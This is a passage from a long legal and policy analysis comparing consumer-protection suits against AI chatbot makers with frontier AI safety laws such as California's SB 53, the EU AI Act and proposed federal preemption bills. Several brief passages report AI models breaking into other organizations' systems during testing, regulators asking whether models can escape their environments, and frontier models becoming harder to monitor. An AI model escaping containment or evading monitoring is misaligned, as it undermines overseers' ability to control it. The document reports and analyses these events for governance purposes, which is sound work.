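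Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later in October, also under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California followed in November with the nuisance and deception suit described earlier. All these cases are at an early stage, and the states still have to prove their allegations.

### Why the frontier statutes barely apply

OpenAI is a frontier developer, but Florida, Texas and the eight states that sued in October have no frontier statute to enforce. Such a statute would have been little help to them, because neither a suicide nor thousands of separate cases of bad medical advice would meet its definition of a catastrophe.

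A mass shooting planned with a chatbot's help might not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, even if it had more than 50 victims. The act's weapons clause doesn't cover guns. A lawyer could argue under its murder clause that the chatbot was like a human accomplice. But that clause applies only when there is no meaningful human oversight, and the developer would point out that a human decided to shoot.

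The model is another obstacle. Florida's complaint, the largest legal action against a frontier developer, blames GPT-4o for several of its worst cases, including Adam Raine's death in April 2025, before SB 53 existed. GPT-4o was also not among the three models that Epoch AI put above 10^26 operations in May 2026, so on those estimates the product did not run on a "frontier model".

The agent incidents fit frontier law much more closely, but California officials decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Iowa and Florida are therefore using consumer law against a danger that legislators wrote frontier laws to address.

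### False claims about safety

The two bodies of law come closest in their rules on what a company may say about safety. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its safety framework. The act exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely repeats a claim without checking it might meet only the first condition.

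Ordinary deception law covers claims about any feature of a product, from its price to its effect on a child's mood, if they are likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them. SB 53 covers a much narrower subject but a wider audience, so a false statement in a letter to a legislator could violate the act even if no customer saw it.

A company's honesty also matters more under SB 53. If a lab runs careful tests, announces that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen, and turns out to be wrong, the exception would probably protect it. The FTC doesn't have to prove bad faith, but it asks whether an advertiser had a reasonable basis for a factual claim, so careful tests would help the lab there too. The two rules differ most when a company believes its statement is true but a reasonable customer would misunderstand it.

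### A lab that skips a test

Suppose the lab behind the tutoring app is a large frontier developer that also sells its own chatbot for $20 a month. In its published framework, the lab promises that outside experts will test whether every new frontier model can help with biological weapons before release. The lab falls behind schedule and releases a new one without the test. Nobody is hurt, but the lab's advertisement for the model reads: "Independent experts tested this model for biological risks. It is our safest yet."

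| Who could sue | Law | What they must prove | Must someone have bought because of the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | SB 53's duty to follow the framework | The lab promised the test and didn't do it | No |
| California's attorney general | SB 53's false-statement rule | The claim was materially false or misleading and concerned catastrophic risk or the framework | No |
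| The FTC | FTC Act | The claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them | No |
| A state attorney general | State deception law | Much the same as the FTC | Usually not |
| A subscriber | State deception law | The claim was misleading and cost the subscriber money | Usually yes |

The attorney general's easiest case is against a company that did not run a test it promised in its framework. The framework is public, so the state needs only evidence that the test never took place, which might come from a whistleblower.

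The advertisement is a separate violation. The lab could invoke the good-faith exception by saying that its marketing department thought the test had gone ahead. That would be a poor defense, because the company could easily have asked its own safety staff, who knew otherwise. "Our safest yet" is harder to challenge than the sentence about experts, since courts often treat vague boasts as opinion.

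Under consumer law, the difficulty is showing that the claim matters to customers. A student who wants help with essays may not care whether the chatbot could also help a terrorist. The FTC would have an advantage because, under its 1983 policy statement, it presumes that explicit claims in advertisements matter to consumers, though the lab could try to rebut that. A subscriber would have a harder time, since she would usually have to say that the claim led her to buy the chatbot or pay more for it, and her loss might be $20.

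SB 53 gives her no claim for that $20. She might try California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people who have lost money sue over business practices that break other laws. No court is known to have decided whether a violation of SB 53 can support such a suit, and the lab would argue that the Legislature let only the attorney general seek the act's penalties.

Consumer law could cost the lab far more than SB 53, under which the skipped test and the advertisement might bring fines of $2 million in total. The Unfair Competition Law lets public prosecutors seek up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may count violations by the number of people a misleading claim reached. With 100,000 Californian subscribers, the theoretical maximum would be $250 million. Courts can award less, but in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading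 marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

Small changes to the facts could take the case outside one law or the other. If the lab had skipped the test and advertised nothing about safety, SB 53 would still apply, but a deception case would have to rest on something the lab had failed to tell its customers. If the lab had done the test and then falsely advertised the chatbot as safe for lonely teenagers, only consumer law would apply. If it had never promised the test, the attorney general could still pursue the false advertisement, but not the decision to release the model untested.

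### Utah's HB 286

Utah's HB 286, introduced in January 2026 by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, would have put rules for both kinds of harm into one statute. *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (Cabrera, 2026) describes how Fiefia presented the bill to a committee by telling the story of Adam Raine. He called Raine's death preventable and blamed it on a company that had rushed out a new model.

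The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), in the substitute version that the committee approved, would have required large frontier developers to publish two plans. The "public safety plan" covers catastrophic risk and closely follows the ten subjects in SB 53. The "child protection plan" applies the same method to risks to children. The developer would have had to assess those risks, reduce them, use outside evaluators, and publish a summary before putting a new or substantially changed model into its chatbot.

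| Matter | Catastrophic risk | Child safety risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Death, injury or severe emotional distress of one minor |
| Models covered | Frontier models, trained with at least 10^26 operations | Any general-purpose model in a chatbot that the developer runs, if minors are likely to use it and it has at least a million monthly users |
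| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | The same |

The bill defined a child safety risk as chatbot behaviour that would count as intentionally or recklessly harming a child if a human had done the same thing. This definition makes it unnecessary to decide what a chatbot intends, but a company might still find it hard to know whether one cruel answer among millions was "reckless".

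The bill's part on children sensibly removed the compute threshold for models, because a small model can manipulate a teenager as effectively as a large one. But that part still applied only to large frontier developers. A companion app with ten million teenage users would have had no duties under the bill if it used another company's model, and the tutoring company would not have been covered for the same reason.

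The bill's false-statement rule covered both kinds of risk and applied to omissions as well as statements. It kept SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The bill also protected any employee of a frontier developer who reported a danger to a child's health or safety through the proper channels, not only safety staff concerned about catastrophes. It gave families no right to sue but did not change their rights under other laws.

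HB 286 would have required OpenAI to write down how it assessed the risk ChatGPT poses to suicidal teenagers, publish the results, and report a death like Raine's to the state. The company would still have been free to leave ChatGPT's responses to those teenagers unchanged. The Florida complaint had to rely on former employees and press reports for a similar history.

Some of Utah's leading AI policy experts worried that Fiefia's proposals could slow progress and bring the state into conflict with the Trump administration, according to Deseret News (2026). That conflict came in February, when the White House wrote to a state Senate leader to oppose HB 286, Axios reported. The House had already put the bill on hold on February 5, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). The bill never passed the House, and the Utah PTA's *Artificial Intelligence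 Transparency Amendments* (2026) lists it as filed on March 6, which in Utah means it died with the session.

The parent-teacher association's page explains the bill almost entirely by its effects on children and doesn't discuss weapons or cyberattacks. That suggests a legislator might cover both subjects in one bill because many more voters have a child who uses a chatbot than have an opinion on model weights. The combination evidently wasn't enough to overcome the opposition in Utah.

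### Subscribers against a slowdown

Consumers' interests can also conflict with frontier safety. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

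Antitrust law protects buyers from competitors who agree to compete less. If four carmakers agreed to delay better engines, drivers would get worse cars for their money, and the same reasoning applies to chatbots. But the law requires an agreement. Four executives who separately say that AI is moving too fast have not necessarily agreed to anything, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour alone is not enough to support a claim that companies agreed. Companies may also generally lobby together for government rules, even ones that would reduce competition.

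The subscribers would have a better case if the labs promised one another to hold back. The common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November come much closer to such a promise. A safety motive might not protect the labs. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Agreeing on how to run a biological test carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to stop training.

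Because of this uncertainty, a company might want permission in advance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

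An exemption is risky because rivals who may discuss release dates for safety's sake can also use those talks to protect their profits. Guidance has a weakness too. A regulator can say that it won't sue over a certain kind of safety talk, but private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers, can still sue and claim three times their losses, so only Congress could reliably protect the companies from suits by their customers.

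Ten days after the subscribers sued, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, invited Altman to support the state's request for an injunction "if Sam Altman meant what he said about slowing down". OpenAI faced one suit in which subscribers treated support for a slowdown as illegal and another in which Florida asked a court to impose one. A court order would be safer under antitrust law than a private pact, because OpenAI would not be acting on an agreement with its rivals.

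### Do consumer suits make catastrophes less likely?

Consumer suits could help by bringing out internal records. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence, a state could ask for test results, safety objections and messages about release dates. Records from one case can also be used in another. Florida's complaint quotes the private diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The diary passages are about profit, not testing, but the GPT-4o records could show how OpenAI treats safety staff when a deadline is close. Under SB 53, by contrast, the public sees only what the company publishes, after redactions.

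A company that expects to lose hundreds of millions of dollars over a hurried release also has a financial reason to allow more time for tests, and that time would help the people who test for biological risks too. Meta's August settlement with nearly every state, which Levy puts at $18 billion, makes losses on that scale believable.

The design changes are less encouraging. Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures and then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens the same month, two months after Florida sued, though it may have planned the product before the lawsuit. Such changes may protect children, but parental controls and break reminders don't reduce a model's ability to hack or to help someone make a pathogen.

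Some evidence counts against the worry that child-safety suits draw attention away from catastrophic risk. Florida's June complaint asked for nothing about how OpenAI develops new models. By September the state wanted independent guardrails on all new models, and in October Iowa sued over agent testing. At least in these cases, lawyers who began with children moved towards frontier risks once the Hugging Face attack gave them an incident to cite.

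Courts may not be able to do much about those risks. If a judge ordered OpenAI to prove that a self-improving model was aligned before building it, someone would have to decide what counted as proof, and researchers have no agreed test. An injunction would also bind only OpenAI and leave its competitors free to continue, so OpenAI's complaint about rules for "just one company" is right on this point, though self-serving.

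The suits may also discourage honesty. Florida used Altman's warnings about extinction as evidence that he knowingly sold a dangerous product. Company lawyers who read that complaint would advise executives to say less about their worries, and perhaps safety staff to write less down. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring large developers to publish their risk assessments, but it lets them decide how candid their summaries are.

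Nobody has measured these effects, and the state cases are too new to show which is larger. Much will depend on the terms of any settlement. A settlement that only added parental controls would not change OpenAI's testing schedule. One that required a minimum testing period before each release, with outside evaluators, would protect teenagers and could also catch a model that a terrorist could use to cause harm.

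## Can one statute cover both?

Utah's attempt to combine the two kinds of rules failed, but the European Union has had both in one statute since 2024. Its AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. South Korea's act is shorter but has the same two parts. China has no general AI statute and mostly regulates services offered to the public.

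### One chatbot under the AI Act

Three parts of the AI Act serve as consumer AI law. Article 5 bans practices such as manipulating people in ways likely to cause them significant harm, or exploiting their age or disability. The high-risk rules require risk management and human oversight for AI intended for listed purposes, including hiring, lending and grading pupils. Article 50 requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI unless that is obvious, and AI-generated content to carry a machine-readable mark. It also protects people who never chose to use AI. For example, a shop that reads customers' facial expressions to pick advertisements must put up a notice, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

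Articles 53 to 55 contain the rules for models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

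Suppose the lab from the earlier examples sells its $20 chatbot in Europe, and the model is above the EU's higher compute threshold. All four parts of the act could apply to that one product:

| Fact about the chatbot | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| It runs on a model with systemic risk | Articles 53 to 55 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| It talks to customers | Article 50 | August 2, 2026 |
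| It exploits a child's age in a way likely to cause serious harm | Article 5 | February 2, 2025 |
| The lab offers a version for ranking job applicants | High-risk rules | December 2, 2027 |

The consumer half has the higher maximum fine. A company can owe up to 7% of its worldwide yearly turnover for a practice banned by Article 5, and up to 3% for breaking the model rules. Each limit has a fixed minimum, which matters only for smaller companies. For Alder, the invented lab with $5 billion in revenue, the maximums would be $350 million and $150 million. The lower figure is 150 times the maximum fine for a single violation of California's SB 53.

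The act also connects its two halves by requiring the lab to explain its model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. The tutoring company would then have some of the information it needs to meet its own duties. SB 53 gives the tutoring company no right to that information.

### The Code of Practice and harmful manipulation

The AI Act states the duties on systemic risk in a few lines. The voluntary Code of Practice gives the detail in its safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, according to a statement by the chapter's chairs on *AI Act Documents*.

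A company that signs the chapter must write a safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date. For each model, it identifies the risks, estimates how likely and how severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The company sends the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. SB 53 requires a public report by the release date but no report to the state before release. A weakness of both the European code and SB 53 is that the company largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

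Signatories must always assess harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They must also look for other risks, which can include harm to democratic processes, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible AI organization.

American frontier laws leave out manipulation, which rarely causes 50 deaths in one incident. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A chatbot that talks one lonely teenager into cutting off his friends would not obviously meet that definition. Article 5 of the EU AI Act fits his case better, if the harm is serious enough. If a model did the same to 100,000 teenagers, both Article 5 and the act's rules for frontier models might apply.

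It makes sense to treat manipulation as a risk of the model because persuasive skill comes largely from training, so the developer can measure it before anyone builds a companion app. Setting a limit is much harder, because the same skill can be used to promote a conspiracy theory or to persuade someone to get vaccinated. An American state that tried to limit persuasive outputs would probably also face a free speech challenge.

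Signing the code doesn't protect a company from enforcement. The EU's legislators wrote in 2026 that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the act. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then show the AI Office that it meets the same duties in another way.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

That remark about codes comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act from July 27. Its best-known change delayed the high-risk rules. Those for uses such as hiring and lending were due in August 2026 and will now start on December 2, 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will start on August 2, 2028. The legislators said technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

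The delay didn't affect the AI Office's powers over models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out. Europe can therefore already enforce its frontier rules, but job applicants rejected by an algorithm must wait another year for the act's main protections. Colorado's protections for applicants start sooner, in January.

The Omnibus also added two bans, in force since December 2, 2026. They cover AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rules if its system is meant to produce such material. It can also break them if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Legislators' examples of these measures include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. A rule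 that protects individuals can thus affect how a developer trains a model, regardless of how much compute the training uses.

The other major change is to who supervises whom. The original Article 75, reproduced in the European Union's *EU AI Act*, let the AI Office supervise a system if the same provider had developed the underlying model. The Omnibus made that power exclusive and extended it to systems and models developed by different companies in the same group. The AI Office now supervises both the lab's chatbot and its underlying model. If the tutoring company builds its app on the lab's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the app.

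Some exceptions leave supervision with national authorities, such as those for AI in critical infrastructure and regulated products, and for certain systems for police, banks and courts. Another exception has the AI Office supervise any AI system built into a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who made the model. If a national authority suspects a violation by a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to act, and the office must answer within four months.

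Putting the lab's model and chatbot under one supervisor is sensible, because the same test results may matter to both. But the tutoring company depends on national authorities, and many governments have been slow to set them up. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, 高 reports.

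### The AI Office's powers and their first use

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents about a general-purpose model, access the model to evaluate it, and require the provider to reduce its risks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. In the United States, comparable powers over frontier models exist only in bills.

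The AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms when it investigates the AI systems it supervises. It can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it defies certain orders. The articles on models don't mention inspections of premises. Officials could therefore search the lab's European office when investigating its chatbot, but for the model alone they would have to rely on documents and technical access.

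A practical advantage of a single statute is that officials can more easily reuse information across cases. What they found in the search could still help a case about the model, because the Omnibus lets the AI Office use that information for any purpose of the AI Act. But the office can use information gathered under the EU's separate law on online platforms only if the company agrees.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their additional duties. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, mostly about safety and copyright. Such requests can lead to a formal investigation but don't begin one.

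OpenAI and Anthropic soon became the main test case. Their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing that summer. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

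Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Among other things, it asked whether the companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was assessing the replies by December 6 and that formal investigations could open that month. No fine or model recall was publicly known by then.

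The companies have a serious legal argument. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this means the act doesn't cover the tests. The exemption doesn't extend to "testing in real-world conditions", but the act defines that as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which is a poor description of a model escaping from a laboratory test.

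As with incident reporting, the Commission has a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol than over OpenAI's more powerful, unreleased model. A recall would also achieve little against the unreleased model, because recalls only remove products from the market.

Staffing may limit the AI Office as much as the law does. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. It also joined an open letter urging EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their compute and test results.

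### Compensation comes from other laws

The AI Act lets people complain to an authority, but it gives an injured person no right to compensation. Europeans seeking compensation rely on older consumer law and on a new directive about defective products. A directive is an EU law that each member state must turn into national law. The Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability but dropped it in 2025.

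The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the nearest European equivalent of the American ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer make a decision they would not otherwise make. If a practice foreseeably affects a vulnerable group, such as children, authorities judge it by its effect on an average member of that group. A companion chatbot that makes a child feel guilty for cancelling a subscription could break this rule, whatever model it runs on. Since 2022, member states have also had to give harmed consumers remedies such as compensation or a price reduction.

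National authorities already apply the directive to developers. In 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a case against DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case after the company promised better warnings.

The revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, while American courts are still arguing about whether it is one. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. Medically recognized psychological harm counts as an injury, which matters for chatbots. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so the lab might owe compensation if a fault in its model made the tutoring app dangerous.

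The directive also helps people prove a defect when they can't see inside the product. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of injury the person suffered. The company can try to rebut either presumption. A family might therefore use a breach of the AI Act to support a claim over a suicide, though courts will have to decide which of the act's duties count as such rules. SB 53 gives the family no comparable help with a claim.

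### South Korea's single act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, also covers both consumer AI and frontier models. Companies must tell users in advance that a service relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, a category that includes hiring and loan decisions, and they must label generated content. Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. A model falls under these developer duties only if it meets the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as California's, and further conditions set by decree.

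The Ministry of Science and ICT is mainly responsible for both halves of South Korea's act. A company can be fined directly for failing to tell users about the AI, but it can be fined for neglecting the safety duty only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act therefore covers both subjects but gives a large developer little financial reason to comply with either half.

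### China's rules for services

China's main rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, took effect in August 2023 and apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content. In December 2025 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed rules for human-like companions, including a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

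Like consumer AI law, these rules apply when a service is offered to the public. But they also include a state check before launch, which American law doesn't require even for frontier models. Much of that check concerns political and other forbidden content, so passing it is weak evidence that a model can't help with a cyberattack.

The Interim Measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They therefore would not cover a Chinese lab that trained a dangerous model and used it only internally, although general cybersecurity and criminal laws would still apply. A government-backed safety framework from 2025 discusses loss of control and the use of AI to help make weapons, but it is voluntary.

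### Where a single statute helps

In Europe, the main benefits of a single statute come from the connections between its parts. A model's developer must give information to the companies that build on the model, and one office can use what it learns about a chatbot in a case about the underlying model. American states could copy those connections without merging their statutes. New York has begun to do so by giving one team in the attorney general's office a role in enforcing both its frontier law and its chatbot laws.

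Combining the rules in one statute doesn't automatically close gaps. The EU put both kinds into one act, yet lawyers still dispute whether it covers a model that escapes during a test. California's SB 53 is much narrower, but it plainly covers catastrophic risk from models that a company uses only internally. The laws differ here because the EU's duties mostly depend on putting a model on the market, while California's begin with training it.

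Shared definitions can also do harm when legislators write them for one half of a statute and apply them to the other. The clearest case is the EU's definition of a serious incident, which was written for AI systems and fits a security breach of a model badly. The definition of real-world testing has the same flaw. Utah's bill avoided the problem by defining catastrophic risk and child safety risk separately, which is probably the better design for a combined statute.

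A combined act also carries a political risk, because when legislators reopen it to delay its hiring rules, lobbyists get a chance to attack its model rules too. In 2026, the Omnibus amended dozens of provisions within eight months of the Commission's proposal. The powers over models survived, but the Omnibus left the faulty definition of a serious incident unchanged.

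## Why does the boundary matter in the fight over federal preemption?

Europe can keep both kinds of rule in one act because one legislature writes them. In the United States, the states have written most of the AI-specific statutes, and Congress can preempt them, meaning override them with federal law. The two House proposals of 2026 are aimed at state rules on how companies develop AI models and would mostly let states keep regulating how people use AI products. Whether a state law survives could therefore depend on whether a court treats it as a rule about development or about use.

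The boundary mattered less in 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state laws restricting AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The moratorium would have covered both chatbot laws and frontier laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

### What an executive order can do to state law

Five months later, President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. His December 11 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and, until Congress passes one, for action against the state laws the administration considers most onerous.

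The order displaced no state law. An executive order instructs federal officials, and federal law overrides state law only if it comes from the Constitution, a treaty, Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it. The order therefore works by giving agencies tasks:

- The attorney general sets up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, for example on the ground that they regulate interstate commerce unconstitutionally.
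- The Commerce Department lists onerous state laws. States on the list lose some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies consider giving certain grants only to states that have no such laws or agree not to enforce them.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The FTC explains when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The FTC's proposed statement about "altered" outputs answers this instruction.

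The lawsuits can succeed only if judges agree. The FCC would need a statute that gives it authority over AI models, which is hard to find in laws written for communication by wire and radio. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out the commission's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules because the commission had no authority of its own over the subject. The funding threat may work better, since a governor who fears losing a grant might veto a bill that courts would have upheld.

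The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal move towards preemption since the order. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). This is right about presidents but slightly too strong about agencies, which can override state law in fields that Congress has assigned to them, though no existing statute plainly assigns AI models to an agency.

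### Which laws the White House would spare

Under the December order, the administration's proposal to Congress must leave three subjects to the states: child safety, most rules on data centres, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. This exemption limits only what the White House may ask Congress to preempt, so the task force could still sue California over a child-safety law such as Adam's Law without departing from the order.

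The order has no general exemption for consumer protection laws. The only state law it specifically criticizes is a consumer AI law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state has since replaced. The order also directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Opponents of SB 53 could argue that its requirement to publish safety frameworks fits that description. Consumer and frontier AI laws are both exposed because the order sorts state laws by how burdensome they are and doesn't distinguish between AI development and use.

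The distinction between consumer AI law and frontier AI governance appears in the recommendations that the White House sent to Congress on March 20, 2026. They cover seven areas, from child protection to the workforce, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. They ask Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens", as quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). Under the recommendations, states could no longer regulate AI development.

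States would keep authority over child safety, fraud prevention, zoning and government procurement, according to an anonymous online summary, *Trump Admin Releases National AI Framework on March 20, 2026*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the administration also asked Congress for privacy protections and age checks on AI services that children are likely to use. These proposals are not binding unless Congress enacts them.

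If that list is accurate, some consumer laws fit it poorly. SB 243's break reminders for known minors count as child safety, but its suicide protocol also protects adults in crisis, who are not fraud victims. Colorado's automated decision law fits even less well, because a rejected job applicant is usually neither a child nor a fraud victim.

### Two bills from the same sponsors

Congress has produced more precise language. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On July 23 they introduced part of that framework as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The comparison below draws on the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan) and the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S.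 House of Representatives, 2026).

| Question | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Which state laws would it displace? | Those specifically regulating the development of an AI model | Those putting new substantive duties on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports |
| For how long? | Three years | No end date |
| Which would it keep? | General laws, common law claims, and laws on use or deployment | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, and rules on state procurement |
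| Who would owe the main duties? | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| What would they have to do? | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, and hire a federally licensed verifier | Much the same, with a yearly compliance audit for all of them and a licensed verifier for the largest |
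| Could officials stop a model? | The summary mentions no such power | Yes, if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| What is its status? | Discussion draft | In two House committees since July 23 |

A licensed verifier would have a harder job than an Illinois auditor, because it would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate as well as whether the company followed its own plan. The FRONTIER Act would also count any loss of control and any theft of a frontier model's weights as a reportable incident, even if nobody was hurt. Under that definition, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the Hugging Face hack fell outside the rules, provided the models were above the compute threshold.

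The bill's emergency power covers development and internal use as well as release. The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. Defying an order could cost a developer $10 million a day.

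This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not have used export rules for that purpose in June, though it might still have tried by citing foreign espionage.

### Where the preemption clauses reach too far

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from covering some developers that it doesn't cover itself. Dogwood, the invented lab whose best model took 5×10^25 operations to train, would owe nothing under the bill, because the duties begin above 10^26. But the preemption clause applies to disclosures about catastrophic risk from "an AI model", which need not be a frontier model, so California couldn't make Dogwood publish a safety framework either.

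Officials couldn't close that gap, because the bill lets them raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Kaplan's disclosure about the compute behind recent Claude models shows that this is a practical problem. The gap is probably the clause's worst flaw, but Congress could easily fix it by limiting preemption to the models and developers that the federal duties cover. A revised draft of the bill has since circulated, so the wording may change.

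The clause may not block enough of the stricter state rules to satisfy its supporters. It covers disclosure, outside checks and incident reports, but it doesn't mention kill switches or bans on particular dangerous capabilities. Read literally, the bill would let California ban a model that can design a pathogen but not require its developer to report on the risk. The developer would argue that the ban conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole, and courts sometimes strike down state laws for that reason.

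The word "new" could also cause trouble, because a state might argue that the clause spares duties that already existed when Congress acted. The sponsors clearly intend otherwise. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. The clause also bars states from enforcing such laws, not just adopting them. A court would still start with the text rather than the sponsors' intent.

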